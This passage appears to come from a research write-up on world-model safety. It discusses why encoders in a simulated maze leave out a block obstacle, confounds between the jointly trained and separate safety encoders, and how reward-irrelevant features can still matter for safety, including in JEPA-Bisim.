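The jointly trained latent performed surprisingly poorly, given that its training rewarded it for predicting hazards. The study does not establish why, but the rarity of block hazards may be part of the reason. The acceptance rates suggest that at most about 12% of hazards involved the block. A network can learn to predict most wall hazards from the ball's position and velocity, so it can considerably reduce its error on the safety labels without using information about the block.

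How the safety information entered training may also matter. In the cart experiment, the target of the extra term was the cart's position itself, and the estimated defect fell sharply. A label that records only "safe" or "hazard" contains less information about what an encoder should keep. However, the cart encoders also received the exact physical state instead of images, and their extra term had a weight of ten, compared with one in the maze.

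The separate encoder may have succeeded for reasons other than being separate. It also used a different type of network, had a latent of 20 numbers instead of 192, and learned to predict a braking time. To isolate the effect of separation, the researchers would need to train the same network on the same safety targets, with and without the world model's loss. They could also increase the weight on the safety labels in the shared model.

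The results come from one simulated maze and one world model. The researchers trained the planner's encoder and the jointly trained encoder only once each, so another run might retain more information about the block. They also trained all the encoders and classifiers on earlier labels that did not count contacts during the pushes, then evaluated them with the corrected labels. The large gap in the scene-pair results is still strong evidence about these encoders, but it does not show how often other world models leave out obstacles.

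### Irrelevant to reward, relevant to safety

In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that a feature is irrelevant to safety because it is irrelevant to reward. In the maze, for example, the block was never between the ball and the goal in the 109 episodes with a reachable goal. The planner could therefore reach most of these goals without information about the block, but the ball could still hit the block if it overshot or took a poor route.

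This matters for methods that deliberately remove irrelevant details. Toso and colleagues designed *JEPA-Bisim* to make planners less sensitive to background changes. Their encoder learns to give similar latents to scenes that lead to similar futures under the policy that collected the data. This can help a robot ignore a new floor pattern. But if that policy always avoided the block, scenes with the block in different places could also have similar futures, and the encoder might give them similar latents too. Toso and colleagues did not test this case.

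Wang and colleagues list three kinds of minimum evidence for failures in a model's internal state: probes of the state, the share of hazards it captures, and interventions. The scene pairs are an intervention. They require a simulator that can move the block without changing anything else, and a tester who already suspects that the block matters.
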